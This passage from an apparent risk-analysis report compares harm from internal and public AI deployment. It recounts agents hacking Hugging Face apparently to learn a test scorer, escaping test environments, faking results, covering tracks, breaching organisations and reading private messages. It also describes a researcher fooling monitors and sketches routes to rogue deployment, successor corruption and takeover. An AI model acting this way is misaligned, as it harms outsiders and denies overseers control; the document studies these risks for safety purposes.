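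The total number of agent-hours doesn't show how unevenly this danger is spread. In the invented company from earlier, 1,000 of the 20,000 internal agents can change training code, and they work 5% of the hours. Suppose an hour with that permission is 100 times as likely to lead to serious harm as any other hour. Those agents then account for about 84% of the risk. Taking the permission away from half of them would cut the total risk by about 42%, whereas shutting down half of all the other agents would cut it by only 8%. Nobody knows the real multiplier, but the number of agent-hours with that permission is more important than the total number of agent-hours.

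Much of the damage from an internal agent's mistakes falls on the company itself, which loses work, money or secrets. Comparing internal and public deployment also requires estimating how much harm reaches outsiders.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The largest known case is the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers store and share models, data and code. OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could exploit software flaws. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI says that the main driver was a highly capable research model used only internally, and that the models were operating under reduced safeguards.

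METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives the most detailed outside account of what the agents did. On 8 July OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, intending to keep them isolated from one another. About 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board by 13 July. About 700 took part in the attack, which began on 11 July. Activity dropped after many of the agents' runs ended on 12 July. METR concluded that the agents seemed to attack mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked.

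The harm to outsiders was small for an attack on this scale. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, Hugging Face recovered records of about 17,600 actions from 9 to 13 July, and the agents were active inside its systems for roughly two and a half days. The only customer content they accessed was five datasets, apparently connected with tests of hacking ability. Hugging Face reported no effect on customers' other models, datasets or software, but it still had to investigate the intrusion and repair its systems. The outcome could have been much worse, because the agents had enough access to run their own code on one of its production machines.

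The attack also shows why the number of agents is a poor guide to harm, since 700 agents working together on one target produced a single breach. For attacks, it is better to count incidents and record the number of agents as a sign of how serious each incident could have become.

Before the attack, OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and breaking out of their test environments, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The agents also accessed other outside systems. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the behaviour had emerged in OpenAI's research environment more than two months earlier. The company judged it a failure of alignment as much as of security. If such warnings are common, they are a better basis for estimating future risk than the few incidents that harmed someone.

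### Other incidents in 2026

*OpenAI, Anthropic Reveal Their Models Breached Organizations* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed at the end of July that its models had breached three organisations. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026) adds that the breaches occurred in misconfigured tests dating back to April, and that a malicious software package made by one model, Mythos 5, ran on 15 systems. The breaches affected more organisations than are known to have had customer data affected in the Hugging Face case, but the figure of 15 systems suggests that the damage was limited.

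Incidents at different companies are not always independent evidence. *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta AI Breaches Shared the Same Testing Vendor* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reports that breaches involving the three companies had an outside testing vendor in common. If weaknesses in that vendor's set-up contributed to all of them, they are weaker evidence of how often agents misbehave in general than the same number of unrelated breaches would be.

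Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, detected data leaving its network on 28 July, and staff stopped every run and isolated the machines within an hour, according to MINT Research's *AI Security and Loss of Control* (2026). GitHub, a site where programmers publish code, confirmed that the AI agent involved had broken the site's terms of service and helped to remove what the agent had left there. The institute called the behaviour "possible, sustained, and new". A week later, CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents implicated in new security breaches* (2026) reported unauthorised actions by agents running on Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol during security evaluations. This may be the same episode, so counting both without checking could record one incident twice.

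On 16 November California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and an alleged wider pattern. The state says OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times, but had made only 27 of these incidents public. The alleged cases involve the code repository RubyGems, the Wikimedia Foundation (which runs Wikipedia), Australian government websites and OpenAI's own research systems. No court has tested these claims, and IBTimes UK notes that the figure does not mean 80 successful attacks.

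California also describes an incident on 20 September, after OpenAI had tightened its security. An agent in a training run allegedly escaped its restricted environment and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI detected this within minutes, but the run continued for another two hours before a person stepped in. At the pace of Anthropic's agents, one agent takes about 90 actions in two hours, and 700 agents take about 63,000. The same delay could therefore matter much more with a group as large as the one in July than with a single agent.

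The newer cases are less clear. *US senators warn White House that AI-enabled cyber threats are outpacing defences* (2026) describes a November letter to the White House from two senators. They cited a test by the Canadian company Cohere in which a Chinese-made model, Qwen, tried to connect to a server in China without authorisation. They also mentioned rogue AI disrupting banking services. However, the top US homeland security official attributed that month's technical failures, including a software problem at JPMorgan Chase, to ageing computer systems. Until someone identifies the AI system involved and the damage it did, the banking claim should not count as realized harm.

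Daily Caller News Foundation's *These AI Agents Are Clawing For Your Data* reports that a Meta employee found that the company's own AI agent, Muse, had read private messages in Signal, an encrypted messaging app, without permission. Reuters found more than 24 internal posts about unprompted actions by the agent. Meta called the actions isolated incidents and blamed several on hallucinations (false statements that a model makes up).

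### Use, testing or training

| Incident | Activity | Known effect on outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents and Hugging Face, July | Testing | Five customer datasets accessed, cost of repairs |
| Anthropic models and three organisations, from April | Testing | Unauthorised access, a malicious package on 15 systems |
| Agent at the UK AI Security Institute, July | Testing by a government body | Unwanted material on GitHub, later removed |
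| OpenAI agent and an outside chatbot, September | Training | Unauthorised contact, no damage reported |
| Qwen model at Cohere, reported in November | Testing by another company | An attempted connection |
| Muse and Signal messages at Meta, late 2026 | Use by employees | Loss of privacy for staff and people who wrote to them |

The cases at the UK institute and Cohere are not internal deployment, since neither organisation had built the model it was testing. Of the other four, two arose in testing, one arose in training, and only the Meta case came from employees using an agent in the ordinary way. The known effect of the Meta case was a loss of privacy, which could also happen to customers, since Meta offers Muse to them too. The comparison therefore depends heavily on whether testing counts as internal. On the narrower definition, which covers only operational work, there is almost no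 public record of harm to outsiders from internal deployment.

This classification also affects how far an analyst can apply a rate from one activity to another. OpenAI's agents had reduced safeguards and had been assigned to break into software, and many of those that began cheating had unknowingly been given impossible tasks. Suppose the July test involved 20,000 agents running for 50 hours each, or a million agent-hours, and led to one attack. At that rate, the 263 million agent-hours on Anthropic's platform would produce about five attacks a week. Nobody has reported anything close to that, presumably because agents writing ordinary code under full monitoring attack outsiders far less often.

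A clean record is only limited reassurance. If a platform went a year without an attack on an outsider, the underlying rate could still be as high as three a year, because a process that averages three a year produces none in about 5% of years. A clean year is also weak evidence about the next one if newer agents are more capable or have wider permissions.

### METR's Frontier Risk Report

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), the broadest outside study of internal agents, was completed before the July attack. It covered 16 February to 16 March 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, the models' raw reasoning, and private information about how the companies used and monitored AI. METR assessed each company as a whole so that it could repeat the assessment periodically, regardless of when models were released.

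METR asked whether internal agents could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents that runs autonomously without human knowledge or permission. It considered whether the agents had the ability, whether they might try, and whether the companies' safeguards would stop them.

METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises evidence on what AI agents can do. Agents did a large amount of engineering work at the companies, and could finish software projects that would take human experts days or weeks if the results were easy to check. They were much weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating an opponent's actions.

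METR found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish, or to look as if they had. Outside artificial scenarios, it knew of no agent that had taken extreme action to gain long-term power. The July attack fits this pattern, since the agents were apparently trying to pass a test.

Monitoring had caught many cases of harmful behaviour, but its quality varied. One METR researcher spent several weeks inside Anthropic playing the part of a misbehaving AI, and managed to disable or fool the monitors with modest effort. But the monitors could not see the researcher's notes and brainstorming, and METR thinks they would have caught the researcher almost at once with that access. Because monitors can often read a model's reasoning, METR concluded that they would be very hard for current models to defeat.

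METR judged that internal agents could plausibly start a small rogue deployment, but could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept one going against a serious effort by the company to shut it down. It expected such deployments to become substantially more robust within months. The Hugging Face attack does not quite fit the definition of a rogue deployment, because OpenAI had launched the agents itself, but nobody had authorised them to collaborate. The attack showed that hundreds of agents could organise, but not that they could survive an attempt to stop them.

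The assessment also documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions, for example by breaking out of test environments, faking results or covering their tracks, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. METR collected them from public documents, private company reports and its own tests. The incidents show what kinds of misbehaviour occur, but they don't measure how often it occurs or how much it harms outsiders.

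METR discloses that any company could withdraw silently at any point before it approved the use of its private information, so readers cannot tell whether another company started and left. A company with embarrassing results would have had the most reason to leave, so the published findings could make the industry look better than it is. Participants could also redact or anonymise private information, and METR noted a redaction only if it thought the missing material was highly relevant to its conclusions.

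The companies had no right to approve the final text, which METR considers an improvement on earlier arrangements. But METR depends on good relations with them. It says it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and tried not to invite comparisons between companies. These choices probably affect the detail more than the main finding, which METR stands by. The greater weakness now is that the assessment ended four months before the attack on Hugging Face.

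METR tentatively planned a second round for late 2026 but had not published one by early December. Its two November publications, the assessment of research speed and the *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), cover only Anthropic.

### Internal harm beside public harm

No published account of these incidents describes a death, an injury or a large theft. The known victims are a few organisations that had to investigate and repair their systems, and some people who lost privacy. Nearly all of this harm is attributable to AI because the agents acted on their own initiative.

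If all 80 incidents alleged by California had harmed an outsider, which is very unlikely, and each had cost $1 million, the total would be $80 million. That is well below the reported American fraud losses caused by AI, estimated at a few hundred million to $2 billion a year. Each incident would have to cost about $4 million for the total to reach $300 million. Public deployment has also led to at least 1.8 million sexualised images and an unknown number of psychological crises, which are hard to express in money. So far, public deployment has done more documentable harm than internal deployment, probably several times more.

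Much less of the internal record is visible. If California's figures are right, OpenAI had published about a third of its incidents, and other companies may have published a larger or smaller share. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* in September that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents. That is so far above 80 that the count must be based on a much broader definition of an incident, perhaps one that includes minor events like Anthropic's blocked actions. Without a common definition, outsiders can't tell whether one company's agents misbehave more than another's.

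Outsiders also learn about incidents late. Anthropic's tests dated back to April, but the public heard about the breaches at the end of July. Hugging Face disclosed its own intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI (2026) published its first account five days later. Even investigators invited by a company see only part of what happened. METR's team spent six days at OpenAI and received about 1,300 transcripts, but it had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which it says are often unreliable. The data was missing a small fraction of the communication of the agents under investigation, and OpenAI could redact private information.

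A large breach of another company would be hard to conceal for long, because the victim may notice it and go public, as Hugging Face did. For breaches alone to make internal deployment as harmful as public deployment, the undisclosed ones would have to be far more damaging than those on record. Sabotage within an AI company has no outside victim at first, so it could stay hidden until a flawed successor model reached the public.

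## Estimating the probability of catastrophe from each kind of deployment

No AI system has yet caused a catastrophe, so analysts cannot estimate the probability of one from past cases. They can instead describe, step by step, how a catastrophe could happen and judge how likely each step is. The estimates for public and internal deployment need to use the same definition of catastrophe, such as any outcome that kills at least 10,000 people or permanently deprives most people of influence over how their society is run.

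### Routes that start inside a company

AI agents that do research could shape the goals of the models that replace them. For this to lead to catastrophe, an agent would first need a harmful goal that its makers did not intend and their tests did not reveal. It would then have to change the next model's training data or code without anyone noticing, and that model would have to keep the goal through the rest of its training. Finally, the company would have to give the new model enough computing power, money or access to do enormous damage. Stix and colleagues point out that companies might also replace safety researchers with such systems, in which case a flawed model could be checking its own successors.

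Anthropic's February 2026 risk report lists eight ways a misaligned model (one with goals its makers did not intend) could lead to catastrophe. They include corrupting the training data of future models, planting hidden weaknesses in code, and doing deliberately poor work on safety research. Two of the eight, sabotaging research at other AI developers and sabotaging decisions in major governments, would happen outside Anthropic. Both presumably require those organisations to use the model, so misaligned models are partly a risk of external deployment too.

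A small group could also use an unreleased model to seize power. The company would need a model far ahead of anything its rivals or the government had. A few people with access would have to direct it without their colleagues or the company's monitoring detecting it. The model would have to give them a decisive advantage, for example by breaking into military systems, before anyone could organise a response. Past coups depended on soldiers and officials, who could refuse to take part, but capable AI agents could do some of those people's work.

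The last internal route is theft. A thief would have to copy the model's weights, find enough computers to run them, and use the model for an attack before defenders caught up. The stolen model would have none of the filters that protect the public version. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a techtrenches.dev blog post sceptical that outsiders can verify the delay it describes, reports that by late October 2026 Anthropic had decided to delay training its next model, partly to protect its weights better, and that in November it put the delay at six weeks or more.

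### Routes that start with public use

A released model could help someone carry out a biological attack that kills thousands. The attacker would have to want mass deaths, get past the model's filters, and receive help that they could not have found elsewhere. They would still have to obtain materials, produce and release the pathogen, and infect enough people before the public-health response contained the outbreak. A cyberattack needs no laboratory, but most break-ins lead to the loss of money or data rather than to deaths. To be as deadly, a cyberattack would have to disable something like hospitals or water supplies for long enough that thousands died before engineers could restore them.

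Catastrophe could happen gradually, without an attacker. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they depend on them. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI does more of this work at lower cost, organisations that keep people in charge will lose out to those that do not, and people will lose the leverage that strikes, taxes and votes gave them. Losses in one area also make losses in another more likely. For example, companies that no longer need many workers can use their profits to influence the laws. Eventually people might be unable to reverse the process, even if no AI system had ever tried to take power.

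Critics can reply that people will still own the companies and elect the governments, and that voters have often forced changes on powerful industries. Kulveit and colleagues think those protections would weaken as human participation mattered less. This disagreement is hard to settle with data, because the early stages would look like ordinary automation. A yearly probability also fits this route badly, because the catastrophe would not happen on a particular date. An analyst can instead estimate the chance that people lose the ability to reverse course within, say, 30 years.

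### A chain of conditional steps

The standard method multiplies together the probability of each step, given that all the earlier steps have happened. The numbers below are invented and cover one route, in which agents corrupt the next model, at one company over one year. The last column gives the result if the step in that row and every step above it were twice as likely.

| Step | Probability | Running product | Final result if this step and those above double |
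|---|---|---|---|
| An internal agent has a harmful goal that tests miss | 5% | 5% | 0.02% |
| It tries to build the goal into the next model | 40% | 2% | 0.04% |
| Monitors and reviewers miss the attempt | 25% | 0.5% | 0.08% |
| The next model keeps the goal and receives wide permissions | 20% | 0.1% | 0.16% |
| It causes a catastrophe before anyone stops it | 10% | 0.01% | 0.32% |

The result is a 0.01% chance of disaster per year, or one in 10,000, the same as for the invented company's agents earlier. Doubling the estimate for any one step doubles the result to 0.02%. Doubling all five multiplies it by 32, to 0.32%, and halving all five reduces it to about one in 320,000. Two analysts whose estimates are all within a factor of two of the table's can therefore get results that differ by a factor of about 1,000.

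Errors partly cancel if they are random. If each of the five numbers is equally likely to be twice too high or twice too low, the result falls within a factor of eight of the truth about 94% of the time. But a person who is optimistic about one step is often optimistic about the others. Small probabilities also leave more room for underestimation. The 5% step could be up to 20 times too low, but the 40% step at most 2.5 times.

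Using a probability measured under the wrong condition is a more serious mistake. The 25% chance that monitors miss an attempt might come from tests on ordinary agents. But any agent that gets that far has hidden its goal from the company's tests, so it is probably better than average at hiding. If monitors would miss it 75% of the time, the final estimate triples. Tests can also miss gaps in real monitoring. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company searched roughly 141,000 records for unauthorised access by its models and missed an incident from January, which a later search found.

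An analyst can also make almost any event look improbable by dividing it into enough steps, since ten steps of 50% each multiply to about 0.1%. Leaving out routes lowers the estimate too, because three separate routes with a 0.01% chance each add up to about 0.03%. For a biological attack, the chain describes a single attacker, so the analyst must multiply the result by the number of people who would try.

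### Surveys and personal forecasts

Surveys ask experts to estimate the probability of catastrophe directly. Grace and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 AI researchers for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. The median answer was 5% for the chance that AI causes human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, but 10% when the question specified that the cause was people's inability to control AI. The narrower event cannot be more likely than the broader one, so the answers partly reflected the wording.

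In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI expert put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median "superforecaster" (someone with an excellent record of predictions on other subjects) put it at 0.38% (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, *Forecasting Existential Risks*, 2023). Spread evenly over the period, those are yearly chances of about 0.04% and 0.005%. The forecasts are four years old, and they don't divide the risk between public and internal deployment, so they can't be used to rank the two.

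Some individual forecasts became much more alarming in late 2026. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking for himself, said there was a "reasonable chance" that within six months a disaster would kill very large numbers of people or someone would overthrow the government. The blogger thezvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, considered it realistic but unlikely that humanity would lose control of its future during 2027. Mother Jones reports that most people in the AI safety community expect such risks to be a few years away. It adds that the community is small and that Christiano is married to another prominent forecaster, Ajeya Cotra of METR. Several alarmed forecasts from this group are therefore weaker evidence than the same number of independent forecasts.

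Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* objects to such figures altogether. Its writers, who spent much of their careers examining predictions of environmental disaster, want people to scrutinise the pathways and the mathematics behind the numbers. This is a good reason to prefer a chain to a bare percentage, because a critic can dispute one step of a chain. However, a chain covers only the routes its author has thought of, while a forecaster who gives a single percentage can allow for others.

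### Anthropic's Risk Report and METR's reviews of it

Companies also estimate these risks themselves. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is the most detailed public example. For misaligned models, Anthropic makes a chain of claims in words. It considers its models unlikely to have strong covert abilities, and it considers unknown misalignment that is both severe and pervasive "very unlikely". If such misalignment existed anyway, Anthropic thinks its safeguards would be "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe.

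Readers can interpret the same words as very different probabilities. Someone who takes "very unlikely" to mean 1% and "somewhat likely" to mean 70% gets a 0.3% chance that such misalignment exists and the safeguards fail. Someone who takes them to mean 5% and 55% gets about 2.3%. Both figures are upper limits, since they ignore the claim that the models probably lack the necessary abilities.

Anthropic judges that external use is less likely than internal use to lead to catastrophe through known misalignment, or through unknown misalignment that appears only in certain contexts. Yet it expresses more confidence in its safeguards for internal use, where it calls prevention "likely", than in those for external use, where it calls prevention "somewhat likely". This is the closest any frontier company has come to ranking the two, but it covers only misaligned models, not cases such as a terrorist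 persuading a well-behaved model to help.

Anthropic's risk ratings have been rising slowly. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) rated the risk from misaligned models "very low, but not fully negligible". By August 2026 Anthropic had raised that rating to "low", according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The company also rated the risk from automated research "low", but with less confidence than before, because its best tests had become too easy for its models. Cyberattacks are one of the two main routes to a mass-casualty attack through public deployment, but Anthropic did not include them among the core threats in its August report, an omission that thezvi criticised in *Anthropic Risk Report*.

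METR has repeatedly accepted Anthropic's ratings while criticising the arguments for them. In May METR (2026) reviewed the February report's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automated research. Anthropic had relied on a staff survey that METR considered too small and poorly worded, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR said it would probably have rejected the conclusion if the survey had been the only evidence. It accepted the rating because of its own tests and the lack of public reports of the model automating a key field of research.

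Public deployment can thus provide evidence about internal risk. METR (2026) made the point more directly in a March review of the risk of sabotage by the same model, saying it would have been less confident if the public had not already used the model for weeks without a major incident. A company that deploys its best model only internally lacks this evidence. But weeks of ordinary public use are weak evidence of what a model would do with permission to train its successor.

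On 20 October METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which covers the misalignment part of the August report. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but removed nothing. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi writes that METR questioned the methodology and affirmed that the risk was low.

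METR's review of 5 November, which covered automated research, rested on much better access. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Anthropic's policy sets two conditions for crossing it:

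1. Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities to advance twice as fast as their fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research.
2. The increase is plausibly due to AI automating research, not to growth in computing power or other resources.

Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic said in August that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. On 9 November, Anthropic said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, probably had not met the threshold by itself. The next day, it announced that the company had met the threshold, based on its overall pace and the models it expected to build. Zinner (2026) points out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that both November statements can be true, because the first concerns a single model and the second concerns the direction of the research.

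The threshold is meant to be crossed before catastrophe becomes likely, so that the company has time to act. According to Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Anthropic planned to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens in its own AI development by the time it reached the threshold. A low rating in July is compatible with a warning in the same month, but the rating goes out of date sooner because it describes models that Anthropic has already surpassed.

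### How far research has sped up

The central figure in the assessment METR published with its November review comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests. METR estimated that scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). It was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and it tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI.

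*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the tests, and falls to 1.4 if the analysis includes models from other companies. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR said that its index may exaggerate real progress because it covers tasks that are easy to check, and that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. METR gave little weight to informal polls in which employees said the latest model made them up to 12 times as fast. The figure could also be too low, because automating more of the research could speed it up further.

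Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the company's redactions make METR's work harder for others to check, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was hard to tell exactly how much faster research had become. Mother Jones reports that OpenAI soon afterwards published richer data on its own research and found only a small increase in the rate of progress on a similar measure. Both findings may be right for their own companies, but OpenAI's result is a reason not to apply Anthropic's figure to the whole industry.

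Faster research could raise the yearly probability in the worked example in two ways. If the 0.01% applied to each new generation of models, a company that trained two generations a year instead of one would double the yearly probability. The probability for each generation would probably rise too, because there would be less time to test each model before it started work on the next one. Cotra calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. METR found no obstacle that would prevent further acceleration over the next 12 months, but its view of possible obstacles changed several times during the investigation, and it was not confident in that finding.

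*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that even public models' research abilities are getting harder to measure. An analyst who relies on test scores for the first steps of a chain should therefore widen the range of their estimate each year.

### Biological and cyber levels of released models

For misuse, the companies' own safety levels are the main evidence of how much a model could help an attacker. These levels describe dangerous abilities, usually before safeguards, so they help estimate only one step toward a catastrophe. Anthropic applied stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 because it could not rule out that the model would help people with basic training make biological or similar weapons. OpenAI first treated a public product as "High" for biology two months later, also as a precaution.

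Anthropic currently offers one model in two forms, according to the document it published with their release in June 2026. Fable 5 is for general use and has safeguards that block high-risk work in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5 has those safeguards lifted and goes to a small number of trusted partners. Anthropic said Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but judged that the model had not crossed its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons.

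In September 2026, OpenAI classified GPT-6 Astra as its first model at "Critical" for cybersecurity, the top level of its safety framework, and said it would restrict the model's full cyber abilities to a small group of testers. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the US government had already asked OpenAI to limit its previous model, GPT-5.6, to trusted partners at first, and before that had asked Anthropic to restrict Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because of their cyber abilities.

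With abilities at these levels, the probability of an attack depends heavily on the filters, and their record is mixed. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic disclosed in August that it had failed to notice a gap in its chemical and biological filters for eleven months, which led it to revise its earlier rating of the risk from known weapons. A company might estimate from tests that its filters stop 99% of dangerous requests, but the true figure would be far lower for any traffic that bypassed the filters. The chain should therefore include the chance that a safeguard is not working at all.

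The most important step for biology is still poorly measured. The randomised trial of novices was inconclusive and used models from mid-2025, and the companies base their levels largely on written tests and expert judgement. A high level therefore makes an AI-assisted attack more plausible but doesn't show how much more.

### AI as normal technology

The most developed sceptical case is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who also led the work on marginal risk. They distinguish between progress in AI methods, the products that companies build with those methods, and people's adoption of the products. They argue that a large advance in a laboratory does not quickly change the world outside it, because adoption is only as fast as organisations can change and is slowest where mistakes are dangerous. Electric motors, for instance, took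 decades to make factories much more productive because owners first had to redesign the buildings and the work.

Narayanan and Kapoor also separate intelligence from power, meaning the ability to change one's surroundings. A very capable system gains power only as people give it access, which they can limit in many ways, such as restricted permissions, monitoring and shutdown. They argue that a system would have to prove itself in minor tasks before anyone trusted it with important ones, so dangerous behaviour would show up while the stakes were still low. For misuse, they would put most defences outside the model, for example in email filters and software patches, because a model often cannot tell a criminal's request from an innocent one. On this view, the risk comes mainly from how society uses AI, and accidents, inequality and concentrated power deserve more attention than a sudden takeover.

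If they are right, the probabilities of the last two steps in the worked chain should be much smaller, and a secret leap inside one company would give a small group less power than the coup route assumes. Other sceptics add that recent gains came with enormous growth in spending, which may not last, and that benefits in ordinary work are harder to find than gains on tests. The Breakthrough Journal writers doubt that AI agents act on their own motives, but still expect governments and criminals to do harm with powerful tools.

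One reply is that AI companies adopt AI faster than other industries. They build the tool, know how to use it, and in most places don't need a regulator's approval to use it in their own research. By August, Claude was writing a large majority of the code in Anthropic's products. Slow adoption in hospitals or banks therefore does little to slow the corruption of a successor model, although that model would still need access to the outside world to cause a catastrophe.

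The attack on Hugging Face weakens the claim that AI gains access only when people grant it, since the agents broke in. Narayanan and Kapoor would expect the earlier warning signs, but their case also relies on organisations responding to them, and OpenAI often did not. They also predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading someone to act against their own interests. The experiment in which AI raised more in donations than professional canvassers is some evidence against this, although the sums were tiny.

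The disagreement depends mainly on how much damage a capable system could do with only the access it can obtain by itself. This question does not arise for gradual disempowerment, in which society hands over the access voluntarily and slowly. Kulveit and colleagues could accept nearly everything Narayanan and Kapoor write about the pace of adoption and still disagree with them about the outcome. Narayanan and Kapoor expect more and more human work to consist of supervising AI, whereas Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to remove the supervisors.

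### Which routes need a large capability gap

A large lead of internal models over public ones is essential to some routes and irrelevant to others.

| Route | Does it need a large capability gap? |
|---|---|
| Agents corrupt the next model | No. It needs capable agents with wide permissions |
| A small group seizes power | Yes. Without a gap, rivals and governments could respond with equally good AI |
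| A thief uses a stolen model | Partly. The thief gains more the further the model is ahead of those already available |
| A public user carries out an attack | No. The public model itself must be capable enough |
| People gradually lose influence | No. It needs wide adoption |

Theft and conspiracy both depend on a gap between the internal and public models, but conspiracy depends on it more. If the internal model is no better than the public one, a thief still gets a version without filters, but conspirators lose most of their advantage.

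Anthropic had a gap between its internal and public models in autumn 2026. It had finished training three models since July that it had not released, according to The Indian Express. Its progress looks about 1.9 times as fast as before with those models included, and about 1.7 times as fast without them. Outsiders who see only public models will therefore underestimate both the gap and the acceleration.

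A company's lead over the public also grows when research speeds up. Anthropic held back an earlier Mythos model from February to June. If research moves at twice its old pace, that four-month delay leaves the public as far behind as an eight-month delay would have before. Companies can also run far more copies of a model than their customers can. thezvi quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford's rough estimate that companies use 10,000 times as much computing power on their AI as members of the public do, which would give them a large advantage even with the same model.

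The gap between internal and public models may widen. Stix and colleagues expect companies to release less of their best work as it becomes more valuable for their own research. Safety measures can also widen the gap. In November, Anthropic was withholding some newer models from general release until its misuse filters improved. This reduces the chance of an attack by a public user, but while it lasts, it also widens the lead that a thief or a small group inside the company could exploit.

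## Choosing between expected harm and tail risk

Two analysts who agree on all the probabilities and death tolls can still rank public and internal deployment differently if one compares expected harm and the other gives extra weight to the worst outcomes. A hypothetical example with fixed numbers separates this disagreement from disputes about evidence.

Source A is a public chatbot that causes 1,000 deaths a year among its 1.2 billion users. Source B is a group of internal AI agents that harms nobody in most years but has a 1 in 20,000 chance each year of killing 10 million people. The evidence on chatbots is consistent with a wide range of death tolls, including A's, but B's numbers are assumptions.

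| Measure | Source A | Source B | Ranked worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths a year | 1,000 | 500 | A |
| Value-at-risk (smallest toll in the worst 0.1% of years) | 1,000 | 0 | A |
| Expected shortfall (average toll in the worst 0.1% of years) | 1,000 | 500,000 | B |
| British limit on large accidents, extended in proportion | Not covered | 50,000 times too frequent | B |
| Average yearly risk of death per person exposed | 8 in 10 million | 6 in 100 million | A |

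### Expected harm and the break-even probability

B's expected harm is 10 million deaths divided by 20,000, or 500 a year, which is half of A's. The break-even probability is the yearly chance of disaster at which the two would be equal:

> break-even probability = steady yearly harm ÷ harm from one catastrophe

The break-even probability here is 1,000 ÷ 10,000,000, or 1 in 10,000. An analyst can judge whether the probability of B's disaster is above or below that figure without estimating it precisely. The figure would rise to 1 in 1,000 if A killed 10,000 people a year, and fall to 1 in 100,000 if B's disaster killed 100 million. If the chatbot in A saved more people than it killed, which is also consistent with the evidence, there would be no break-even probability, and B would rank worse however unlikely its disaster was.

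The usual defence of averages is that actual results approach them over many repetitions. An insurer with a million policies, for example, pays out close to the expected amount each year. B does not repeat often enough for this to happen, and its toll is never the expected 500. Over 50 years there is a 99.75% chance that it kills nobody and a 0.25% chance that it kills 10 million or more.

A better defence of expected harm doesn't depend on repetition. Suppose that each of the world's 8.3 billion people is equally likely to be one of the victims. A then adds 12 in 100 million to everyone's yearly risk of death, and B adds 6 in 100 million. If a government could remove only one and chose B, it would leave everyone with twice as much added risk as if it had removed A. Anyone who wants to give the tail extra weight has to explain why that is worth the additional risk.

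### Expected shortfall

Bankers have argued about a similar choice for decades. Their traditional measure, value-at-risk, is the smallest loss in the worst few per cent of cases. B's disaster happens in 0.005% of years, so even among the worst 0.1% of years, most have no deaths, and B's value-at-risk at that level is zero. Acerbi and Tasche (2001), in *Expected Shortfall*, criticised value-at-risk because it doesn't measure how large the losses beyond its threshold are, and proposed using the average loss in the worst cases instead. The disaster happens in one in 20 of B's worst 0.1% of years, so B's average loss in those years is 500,000 deaths.

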